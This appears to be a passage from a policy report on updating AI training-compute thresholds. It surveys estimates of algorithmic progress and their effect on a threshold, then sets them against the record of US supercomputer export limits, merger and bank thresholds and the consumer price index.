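It would not make sense for a single law to include both changes, because developers would then have to report only training runs that the law already prohibited. Where a ban applies, the reporting threshold has to be below the ban's and fall with it. The MIRI draft has this structure, with monitoring from 10^22 operations and a ban above 10^24. A country without a ban could require a short notification above a low threshold that falls with algorithmic progress, and a full examination only above a higher threshold that rises with the frontier. The falling threshold would still bring in more small developers, but each would have much less to do.

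## Can algorithmic progress be measured well enough to drive a formula?

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year, a figure that comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. Studies of newer models mostly find faster progress, while experiments on small models find slower progress. An efficiency-linked formula lowers the threshold at the measured rate, so it needs a single number, but the central estimates now range from about 1.6× to 60× a year.

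Policymakers already get different estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress depending on what they read. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) gives 2× to 6× a year, citing one study from 2024. Six months later, Barnett gave 3× to 60×.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability an earlier model reached. Frontier progress is the compute that better algorithms save the developer of the most capable model, compared with reaching the same capability by older methods. Frontier progress is much harder to observe because nobody has trained a 2018 design with 2026 amounts of compute, so researchers have to estimate what such a run would have achieved.

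Later developers can catch up faster because they know the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one is called distillation. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper without giving access to higher ones.

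The right rate for a formula therefore depends on whether the law lets leading companies keep training larger models. Where they do, smaller developers always have a better model to copy, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed capability should follow catch-up progress. Under an effective ban, nobody has built the dangerous model, so developers below the limit cannot distil it. Frontier progress is then the better guide, and a treaty that used the catch-up rate would probably lower its limit too fast.

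### A line through the cheapest models

The most direct way to measure catch-up progress is to choose a score on a set of tests and list, in order of release, each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. A line fitted to the logarithm of these models' compute against release date gives the yearly rate of progress.

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft agreement, estimated the rate of algorithmic progress in December 2025 for models released from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an average of ten benchmarks, and repeated the calculation at a range of capability levels. The median rate was 16× a year, and a mean weighted towards the levels with better data was about 60×. Ho reports that Scher's overall judgement, which also drew on other evidence, was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

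The mean is much higher than the median because a few capability levels gave extreme results, including one of about 30,000× a year. Each line passes through only a handful of models. Ho notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 240 million×, in a year. More plausibly, xAI had used an unusually large amount of compute for the result.

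Errors in the data also do more damage when the estimate counts only the models that reached a given score with the least compute. If a database understates the compute of one small model, that model determines the trend. If it overstates a model's compute, the model usually drops out of the estimate, unless it was the first to reach the score.

The measured rate of progress depends just as much on which developers are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The least compute needed to score 15%, after correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among ten major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. If each fall took two years, the yearly rates would be about 7× and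 90×.

### Fitting a statistical model

A statistical model can use every model in a dataset and divide their improvement into a part due to scale and a part due to time. Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues produced the familiar 3× figure this way in 2024, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In a simplified form that leaves out the number of parameters, their equation is:

ln L = constant − β × ln D − β_year × t

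L is a model's loss, D is the amount of training data and t is the year of release. β measures how much extra data lowers the loss, and β_year measures how much the loss falls each year when data stays the same. Dividing β_year by β gives the yearly growth rate of efficiency, because it converts a year's improvement into the extra data that would have lowered the loss equally.

According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the 2024 study covered 231 models. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×, which is the source of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ho's review gives a much wider interval for the same study, 1.5× to 64× a year, after an update to the data.

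A difficulty with newer models is that benchmarks stop being informative once models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models on one scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since Meta had trained each generation by a single recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, leaving out distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer could have gained as much by multiplying its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so the estimate is 6× a year.

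The formula depends on k, the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of k vary widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated 4× a year (95% interval 1× to 10×) from Llama 2 alone and 20× (7× to 50×) from Llama 3.1, and could not explain the difference. Their central estimate rose to 9× when they followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones. Another statistical estimate from 2025, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, was 3× (2× to 40×).

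### Developers are not equally efficient

The 2024 equation treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) objects that some developers have better algorithms and choose how much data and compute to use accordingly. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the equation attributes to data part of what the algorithms achieved, and so understates algorithmic progress. If they instead use less data, because they can lead without it, the equation overstates progress.

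In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate of algorithmic progress was 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between a developer's data and its algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 study overestimated the rate of algorithmic progress. It estimated β at about 0.04, but experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, it could be about nine times too high, in which case an estimate of 3× a year would fall to about 1.13×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two values could differ for other reasons, including the size of the models. Ho, who led the 2024 study, concedes that the objection could be devastating.

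Mertens and colleagues partly address this problem by giving each major developer its own term in the equation. They find that Microsoft's models use compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times as efficiently. The progress shared by all developers was 7.5× between the first and last periods in the data, whose midpoints are about 1.6 years apart, or roughly 3.5× a year.

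That support for the old figure is fragile. The same regression puts shared progress at 7.8× by the middle period, so all of it came in the first half. Among the major developers alone, the estimate over the whole span is 2.2×, which is not statistically distinguishable from no progress. On a mathematics test, by contrast, the figure rises from 7.5× to 11×. A regulator who ran this regression every year could get a very different rate each time, even if the pace of research stayed the same.

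### Experiments and gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid the problem Whitfill describes because researchers choose the algorithm and the compute themselves. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new methods to find where past efficiency gains had come from. The 2024 study implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

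The researchers first changed individual components, such as the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters during training. Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. The separate gains, including the transformer's, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Even after including published estimates for untested changes such as better data, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

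They then compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the design it replaced, over a range of model sizes. Some loss is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Above that minimum, the loss fell with training compute C as follows:

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute than the LSTM's, so its advantage grows with scale. The first version of the paper gave an efficiency gain of 6.3× at 10^15 operations and 26× at 3 × 10^16, and the revised version gives 7.9× and 29×. Setting the two expressions for loss equal shows that the gain is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the compute used by the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore almost doubles the gain.

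A second change, the switch to Chinchilla scaling, also mattered more at larger scales. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers following an influential 2020 rule had been making their models too large for the amount of training data. Chinchilla scaling, named after the model that demonstrated it, corrects that balance.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023. At that scale, the move from the LSTM to the early transformer improves efficiency 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. Together, these multiply to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. In their first version, they had extrapolated to 10^23 operations and found a gain of more than 20,000-fold, which Ho converts to 2.23× a year.

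The extrapolation is very long, since even the largest experiments used less than 10^18 operations. The final set took three days on eight chips of an older type. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, which is about 1.8× or 2.6× a year. The evidence that the gain grew between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 operations is much firmer, because the researchers measured that growth directly.

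Scale-dependent gains also make the measured rate of progress depend on the baseline design. Suppose developers keep using the same modern transformer and only increase their compute. Their algorithms would appear to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, but would show no improvement against an earlier transformer. If a statute defined its index relative to an old design, the index could therefore rise steadily even in years without any new algorithms.

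### Whether one rate holds at every scale

If efficiency gains depend on scale, a rate measured on the largest runs is wrong for smaller ones. An efficiency-linked formula makes this error worse over time because it keeps lowering the threshold towards smaller runs. For example, officials might measure gains of 3× a year in runs of 10^26 operations and apply that rate to a threshold that had already fallen to 10^23. If algorithms improve more slowly at that smaller scale, the threshold would fall too fast.

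Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies this reasoning to the MIRI draft. In the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, efficiency improved about 21,400-fold as training runs grew, but only 155-fold at a constant 10^18 operations. A cap on training runs might therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as limit compute. If so, the cap would not need to fall as fast as 3× a year, and governments would have less need for the draft's restrictions on research.

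The argument is stronger for methods that nobody has yet tried at large scale than for those already in use. A cap at 10^24 operations would still let developers use everything that works up to that scale. Forethought also acknowledges that the evidence comes from pre-training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, has probably driven much recent progress, and nobody has measured how its efficiency changes with scale.

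Two newer studies confirm that progress is slow in small models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analysed a public competition to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Efficiency improved about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.2× a year after an uncertain adjustment for better data. Some of the winning techniques may work only at that size.

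*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined published training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 operations. Better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and dataset together improved it only about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year, compared with the 44-fold gain that multiplying the two figures would give. Separate gains did not simply multiply in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments either, so officials cannot build an index by multiplying published improvements.

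Mertens and colleagues, however, found that technical progress mattered most for small models, while compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. The two findings are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed dataset, without distillation or later training, while Mertens and colleagues used test scores, which reflect every technique a developer applied. Small models may have gained little from new architectures and a great deal from better data and from imitating larger models. A compute threshold has to allow for both kinds of progress, since either can let developers train a capable model with less compute than the threshold.

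### What the spread does to a threshold

The error bars on the published estimates of algorithmic progress in Ho's review range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess for all training, including the later stages, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its work on the subject, includes no later overall estimate.

The table applies the main estimates to a threshold that starts at 10^25 operations.

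| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Threshold after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Small-scale experiments (Patel and Han; Gundlach) | 3.9 × 10^24 |
| 2.1× | Extrapolated experiments (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 3× | Statistical model, 2012 to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6× | Statistical model, many benchmarks (Ho and colleagues) | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess (Epoch AI) | 10^23 |
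| 16× | Cheapest models, Scher's median | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60× | Cheapest models, Scher's weighted mean | 2.8 × 10^21 |

The highest threshold is about 1,400 times the lowest. With A100 chips running at their rated speed for a week, a developer would need about 20,000 chips to reach the highest threshold (3.9 × 10^24 operations) and 15 to reach the lowest (2.8 × 10^21). A law that used the lowest threshold would apply to many university departments as well as large AI companies.

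Across this range of estimates, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress can affect the threshold more than the choice between an efficiency-linked and a frontier-linked formula, which made a 180-fold difference over two years in the earlier example.

Errors also compound. If the law uses a rate of g₁ and the true rate is g₂, the threshold after t years is too low by a factor of

(g₁ / g₂)^t

A law that assumed progress of 10× a year when the true rate was 3× would set the threshold 3.3 times too low after one year and 11 times too low after two. If it assumed 3× and the true rate was 10×, the threshold would be too high by the same factors. Ho's 80% interval runs from a fifth of his best guess to five times it, so a formula using 10× could be wrong by a factor of 25 after two years, even if the true rate lay within the interval.

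Not all of this spread is error, because the 1.6× and 60× estimates measure different things. The low figure is for pre-training tiny models with public methods, while the high one measures how quickly any developer, using any technique, has matched existing test scores. No constant published so far could safely drive a formula for years, but legislators can narrow the choice by deciding which kinds of progress the index should count.

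### Data, distillation and later training

Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for these gains, because much of what remains after subtracting the effect of compute comes from better data. Patel and Han's experiment supports this for small models, though they warn that careful filtering may help large models less. The source of the gains matters for the index, because data can suit one test better than another, but not for the threshold, since a developer needs less compute either way. Patel and Han found that models trained on The Pile, a varied dataset that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse on their multiple-choice questions than models trained on an older collection of web pages.

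An index should also exclude savings that do not reduce the number of operations. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers a recent model that matches GPT-2, from 2019, at about 1/600 of the training cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, better use of the hardware 2.5 and better data 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the operations a law would count. Their combined factor is 40 over seven years, or about 1.7× a year, whereas an index based on cost would show about 2.5× a year because it would include the hardware savings. The breakdown is a rough guess by a self-described non-expert.

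Estimates of algorithmic progress depend partly on how they treat distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities and used about 3% of its training compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's training, which makes this look like an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold. Counting the larger model's compute as well would eliminate the saving. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models to isolate the effect of each model's own compute, though developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. Scher included them. Scher's choice makes more sense for a law that counts only a model's own training, because a distilled model can be just as dangerous as one trained from scratch.

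The largest gap in the data is on post-training. Ho found too little public information on the compute it uses to calculate a trend. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a gain of roughly 10× on some benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 by doing more post-training on a smaller model. An index that covered only pre-training would leave out much of that change.

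Reasoning models also use more computation per answer. Suppose a new model reaches a given score with a tenth of the training compute but needs a hundred times as much computation per answer. An index of training efficiency would record a tenfold improvement, which would benefit someone who wanted a single dangerous answer but might not benefit someone who needed millions. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models from their data because they had no figures for this computation. A legal index would need to specify how much computation a model may use during the test.

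An efficiency index cannot capture some advances. Byrnes mentions the ability to work with images and to use software tools. If older methods could never reach a capability with any amount of compute, we cannot calculate a finite compute saving. An index of the compute needed for familiar tests could stay flat while models learned to do something new and dangerous.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

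Larger experiments would help most in showing whether gains keep growing with compute, and Ho, Patel and Han all call for them. At the price assumed earlier, $300 million for 10^26 operations, a run of 10^22 operations costs $30,000. Patel and Han trained 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10^18 operations. Repeating all 49 at 10^22 would cost about $1.5 million, before the extra runs needed to tune each one. Extrapolating to a threshold of 10^25 would then span three orders of magnitude instead of more than six.

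Experiments cannot cover methods that companies keep secret. For those, whoever runs the index would need confidential figures for the compute used in each stage of training, and a record of any larger model whose outputs were used as training data. With this information, analysts could estimate the rate of algorithmic progress with and without distillation, and finally measure progress in post-training. Whitfill's objection would still apply, because companies choose their own compute. To address it, Whitfill suggests randomly assigning compute or algorithms, or finding cases where something unrelated to a company's algorithms changed how much compute it could use.

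The tests need as much care as the compute figures. Developers can train a model to do well on a known benchmark without making it much more useful, which makes progress look faster than it is. Officials could keep part of each test secret, fix the computation allowed per answer and report results for each capability separately. If the compute needed for hacking fell 10× in a year and the compute needed for biology fell 2×, an average would understate progress in hacking and overstate it in biology.

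Better measurements of past progress would not guarantee a good forecast. Tadepalli models what happens when AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI. In 49% of his simulations, progress accelerates and sustains itself even with a fixed amount of compute. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, more than all his other inputs combined. A formula with a constant rate would fail badly in such a period, even if the rate had been accurate when legislators chose it.

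A formula could avoid much of this by using the measured compute requirement instead of a yearly rate. Officials would find the least compute that now produces a chosen capability, divide it by the amount needed in the starting year, and multiply the original threshold by that ratio. If the requirement had fallen from 10^25 to 2 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would fall to a fifth of its original level. If each ratio could be wrong by up to a factor of three, so could the threshold in any year, but the error would not compound as it does with a rate. However, somebody would have to repeat the measurement on new models every time, because if officials skipped a year, the law would have to fall back on either an old threshold or a forecast.

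## How formulas and negotiated numbers have fared in other fields

No government has had an AI compute threshold long enough to show which way of updating it works best, but the United States has more than thirty years' experience with a similar number, the speed above which a computer needs an export licence. Presidents, Congress and foreign governments have all helped change it, and in 1999 defence officials successfully opposed an automatic formula.

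### Export limits on fast computers

From the early 1990s the US government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures speed, whereas training compute is a total. Exporters needed a licence to sell the fastest machines to certain countries, because a foreign government could use them for military work such as designing nuclear weapons. In January 1996 the Commerce Department began sorting countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and until 2000 its speed limit was lower for military buyers than for civilian ones.

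The table shows the speeds above which exporters needed a licence, using the tier 3 limits from 1996 onwards. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006).

| Date of change | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
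| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but very unevenly. According to the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (2000), ordinary microprocessors became eight times as fast in the four years after the 1996 limits took effect, or about 1.7 times as fast each year. The limits fell well behind over the same four years, with the civilian limit rising only 1.8-fold and the military limit 3.3-fold. Four more increases in the next two years raised the civilian limit to 27 times its 1996 level and the military limit to 95 times. Both then exceeded the roughly 23-fold gain that chips would have made over the six years at their earlier rate.

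By the summer of 1999 the delay had become embarrassing. At a White House briefing (*Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley*, 1999), Podesta said a mail-order laptop would exceed the military limit of 2,000 MTOPS by the autumn. Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that would have come under the controls if the government had not changed them.

A reporter then asked whether the government would index the limit to something like the fastest computer in America, since the industry wanted more certainty. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, replied that national security officials had argued against automatic indexing and wanted people to judge every six months what the new machines meant for security. Podesta had said earlier in the briefing that the administration's long-term aim was to stop relying on ad hoc judgments, so the White House had not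 entirely settled the question.

In 1999, President Clinton ordered his advisers to recommend updates to the limit every six months (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). This worked while he was in office, and the next three increases came roughly five to seven months apart. His successor raised the limit once, a year later, and then did not change it for four years. Officials can evidently keep up with rapidly improving hardware, but no law required the six-monthly reviews.

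### Notice to Congress

Congress had meanwhile slowed changes to the controls. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, signed in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of several departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* called it the first tightening of these controls in recent history.

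The president could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. According to Counsel Stack's text of *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, the report had to cover whether other countries sold computers of that speed, all their significant military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

With hardware improving 1.7-fold a year, a level that was right on the day of the report would be about 1.3 times too low after 180 days. In practice the delays overlapped, so exporters were working to levels that the government had already decided to replace. The notification level of 6,500 MTOPS took effect on 23 January 2000, and nine days later the administration announced a rise to 12,500. That level was due to take effect on 14 August, but by then the White House had already announced the next one, 28,000.

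The wait nonetheless had support in Congress. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1998 act's requirements for computer exports.

### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found the president's reports inadequate. Its most detailed criticism concerned the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The administration had justified this by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early that year, and it listed ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing such a server and that some of the others had no plans to.

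The prediction had come from an industry coalition that had written to the Commerce Department asking for a higher limit. Officials accepted it without studying the market themselves, and told the auditors they lacked the resources for an independent study. The commercial stakes were also small. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

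The administration also said little about military uses. A 2001 government study had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help Chinese nuclear weapons designers. The new limit of 190,000 MTOPS was 19 times higher. Defence officials told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on what a buyer could do with the machines.

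The State Department accepted that the report had gaps but made a serious argument that controls no longer worked, because a country could link many slower machines into a cluster. GAO's own *Export Controls* (2000) had found that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from freely available parts when the limit was 28,000. But experts told GAO that such clusters were harder to run than to build, and a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found them inferior to a single fast machine. A higher limit therefore still gave foreign buyers something they could not easily make themselves.

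The duty to publish reasons allowed Congress and auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to check them, but it did not ensure that they were sound. GAO repeatedly found similar faults, and each increase still went ahead.

### Replacing the measure

Raising the MTOPS threshold could not fix flaws in the measure itself. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments concluded that MTOPS was already a poor basis for controls. The formula counted simple operations that cheap chips could by then do in bulk for sound and video, so it overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and were especially useful for weapons research.

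In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The new measure counts only high-precision floating-point operations, in trillions per second, and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others to give a figure in weighted teraflops (WT). The new limit of 0.75 WT allowed vector computers about 0.83 trillion operations a second and other computers about 2.5 trillion.

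The US government took more than ten years to act on the 1995 study, partly because Congress had written the old measure, MTOPS, into the 1998 act. In 2002 the Commerce Department told GAO that it would need a change in the law to drop MTOPS. The administration eventually reported the new limit to Congress under the existing law, which still referred to MTOPS. If a legislature writes floating-point operations into an AI law and training compute later stops being a useful guide, its successors could face the same difficulty.

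The 2006 revision also revealed numbers that officials had forgotten. One clause on licence applications still used a level of 500 MTOPS, which the Bureau admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limit. Another control, on exports to countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, started at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from 1985. An index could have adjusted such secondary numbers along with the main one.

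GAO criticized the new limit, as it had the old one. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006), GAO wrote that it could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 WT over the other levels they considered. Officials had relied partly on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers based on self-reported figures. The Commerce Department answered that experts everywhere used the ranking and that its figures agreed with Defense Department tests, but the department did not document how many machines officials had compared.

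### Agreement among forty governments

Other governments set limits too, mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that decide by consensus which military and dual-use goods to control and then each change their own rules. The United States sometimes raised its limit before the group agreed to do so. After its 2002 increase, the US limit was 190,000 MTOPS while the group's was still 28,000, which gave American exporters an advantage over foreign rivals. State Department officials feared that acting alone would make it harder to reach agreement on other goods.

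The change of measure in 2006 went more smoothly. The United States proposed it to the group in April 2005, the members agreed in December, and the new American limit took effect the following April. Later changes were mostly slower. The members agreed on an increase in December 2009, but the president's report did not reach Congress until 7 February 2011, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. With the 60-day wait, the increase could not take effect for at least 16 months after the agreement. The United States had put many of the other changes from the same meeting into force by September 2010, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010). The increase that members agreed on in December 2011 took effect only about seven months later, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*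 (2012).

In December 2021 the members agreed to raise the limit from 29 to 70 WT, because new servers were about to exceed it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023), the Commerce Secretary reported to Congress on 13 January 2023 and the new limit applied from 14 March, 60 days later and about 15 months after the agreement. The members expected the new limit to last a few years.

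From 2006 to 2023 the limit rose 93-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year. The world's fastest supercomputer became nearly 4,000 times as fast between the end of 2005 and 2022. The members largely intended this slower pace, because they were following ordinary commercial servers rather than the fastest machines. Their revisions show that a large group of states can keep updating a technical limit for decades, provided that none of them objects strongly to the direction of change.

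That condition is the main reason not to expect the same of AI thresholds. Every increase from 1994 onwards loosened the rules, as exporters wanted, whereas each update to an AI threshold linked to algorithmic efficiency would tighten them. The one clear tightening in the American record, the 1998 act, came from Congress rather than a routine review. Computer speed was also easier for officials to measure than algorithmic efficiency is, because anyone with access to a computer can test its speed, and makers advertise it.

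### A merger threshold that follows national income

American merger law has used an automatic formula for more than twenty years. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days, before completing it. The basic threshold was a deal worth $15 million, and Congress left it there for 24 years while consumer prices roughly tripled. In fiscal year 2000 the agencies received almost 5,000 notifications. Congress raised the threshold to $50 million in 2001, and notifications fell to about 1,200 in fiscal 2002, partly because a merger boom had ended.

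Congress also arranged for the new threshold to follow gross national product (GNP), the total income of a country's residents, from 2005:

threshold = $50 million × (GNP in the latest fiscal year / GNP in fiscal year 2003)

The Commerce Department's statisticians calculate GNP. The FTC uses their figures to calculate the new threshold and publishes it in the Federal Register each January, and it takes effect 30 days later. The threshold was $53.1 million in 2005 and is $133.9 million in 2026, an average rise of about 4.6% a year counted from the 2003 base. It fell in 2010 and 2021, after recessions, without any action by Congress.

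The statute names the statistic, the base year and the publisher, so the FTC has no discretion over the size of the change. Statisticians produce GNP for many other purposes, and no company planning a merger could noticeably affect it. Companies can still dispute how to value a particular deal, but not the threshold itself. Because the FTC calculates each change from the 2003 base, an error in one year's figure does not carry over into the next. An AI threshold would have the same advantage if it were based on a newly measured compute requirement instead of an assumed yearly rate.

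The important decision was which statistic to use, and Congress made it only once. If it had chosen consumer prices, the threshold would now be about $87 million. Neither index measures whether a merger of that size is likely to harm competition. But the agencies can challenge a harmful merger of any size, much as the European Commission can designate an AI model below its threshold.

The comparison with AI is weakest on speed. The largest yearly rise in the merger threshold was about 10%, in 2023, so a company that planned a deal around the previous year's figure was never off by more than about that much. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, an AI threshold linked to it would fall by 10% in about five weeks. The United States also had decades of experience in measuring GNP before Congress tied the merger threshold to it, and there is no comparable statistic for algorithmic progress.

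### The $50 billion bank

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis, imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. These companies had to hold more capital and cash, undergo stress tests and plan for their own failure. Congress did not index the threshold. The Federal Reserve could raise it for some of the rules if a council of regulators recommended doing so, but the Fed never did. Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, later said that the $50 billion threshold had been a mistake.

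Congress took almost eight years to change the general threshold for applying stricter rules to banks. In May 2018 it raised the threshold to $250 billion in assets, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. The Federal Reserve kept the power to apply the stricter rules to banks with $100 billion or more.

Indexing would not have avoided this fight. The American economy grew by about 37% in dollar terms between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold linked to it would have risen to about $69 billion. Congress chose a figure more than three times as high because it had changed its mind about which banks needed strict rules. A formula can correct for growth or inflation, but it cannot resolve a disagreement about whom the rules should cover. Governments would have a similar disagreement if some wanted an AI threshold to identify dangerous models and others wanted it to identify the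 leading ones.

The new threshold was soon tested when Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review the following month found that the looser rules after 2018 had weakened its supervision, though it is uncertain whether the old rules would have saved the bank. Legislators who reopen a statute to correct a bad number may replace it with another bad one.

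Bank regulators have since begun to index some thresholds. In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted a rule that raised a number of thresholds in its own regulations and tied them to consumer prices. Banks now need an independent yearly audit once they reach $1 billion in assets, up from $500 million. The agency will normally adjust the figures every two years, and sooner if inflation is high. It sensibly reset the thresholds by judgment before indexing them, because an index preserves any error in the starting number. The agency could not do the same for thresholds that Congress had written into statute.

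### A price index that ran too high

An automatic rule is only as accurate as its index, and the United States found an error in one such index, the consumer price index (CPI). Social Security pensions and income-tax brackets rise with consumer prices. In 1995 the Senate Finance Committee appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin of Stanford University, to examine whether the CPI overstated increases in the cost of living.

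The Boskin Commission reported in December 1996 that the US consumer price index overstated inflation, then about 3%, by about 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Roughly 0.4 points came from substitution. When beef gets more expensive, many people buy chicken instead, but an index with a fixed basket assumes they buy the same amount of beef. Another 0.1 came from shoppers moving to cheaper stores. The largest part, 0.6 points, came from new products and better quality, which statisticians find much harder to measure. Mobile phones did not enter the index until 1998, about 15 years after they went on sale.

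Small yearly errors in the index were expensive because they compounded and because so much money depended on it. The commission estimated that, if nothing changed, the bias would add $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006 and $691 billion to the national debt by then. Politicians who wanted to balance the budget therefore had a strong interest in the finding. Critics pointed out that the commission's members had said publicly that the index ran too high before they were appointed to examine it.

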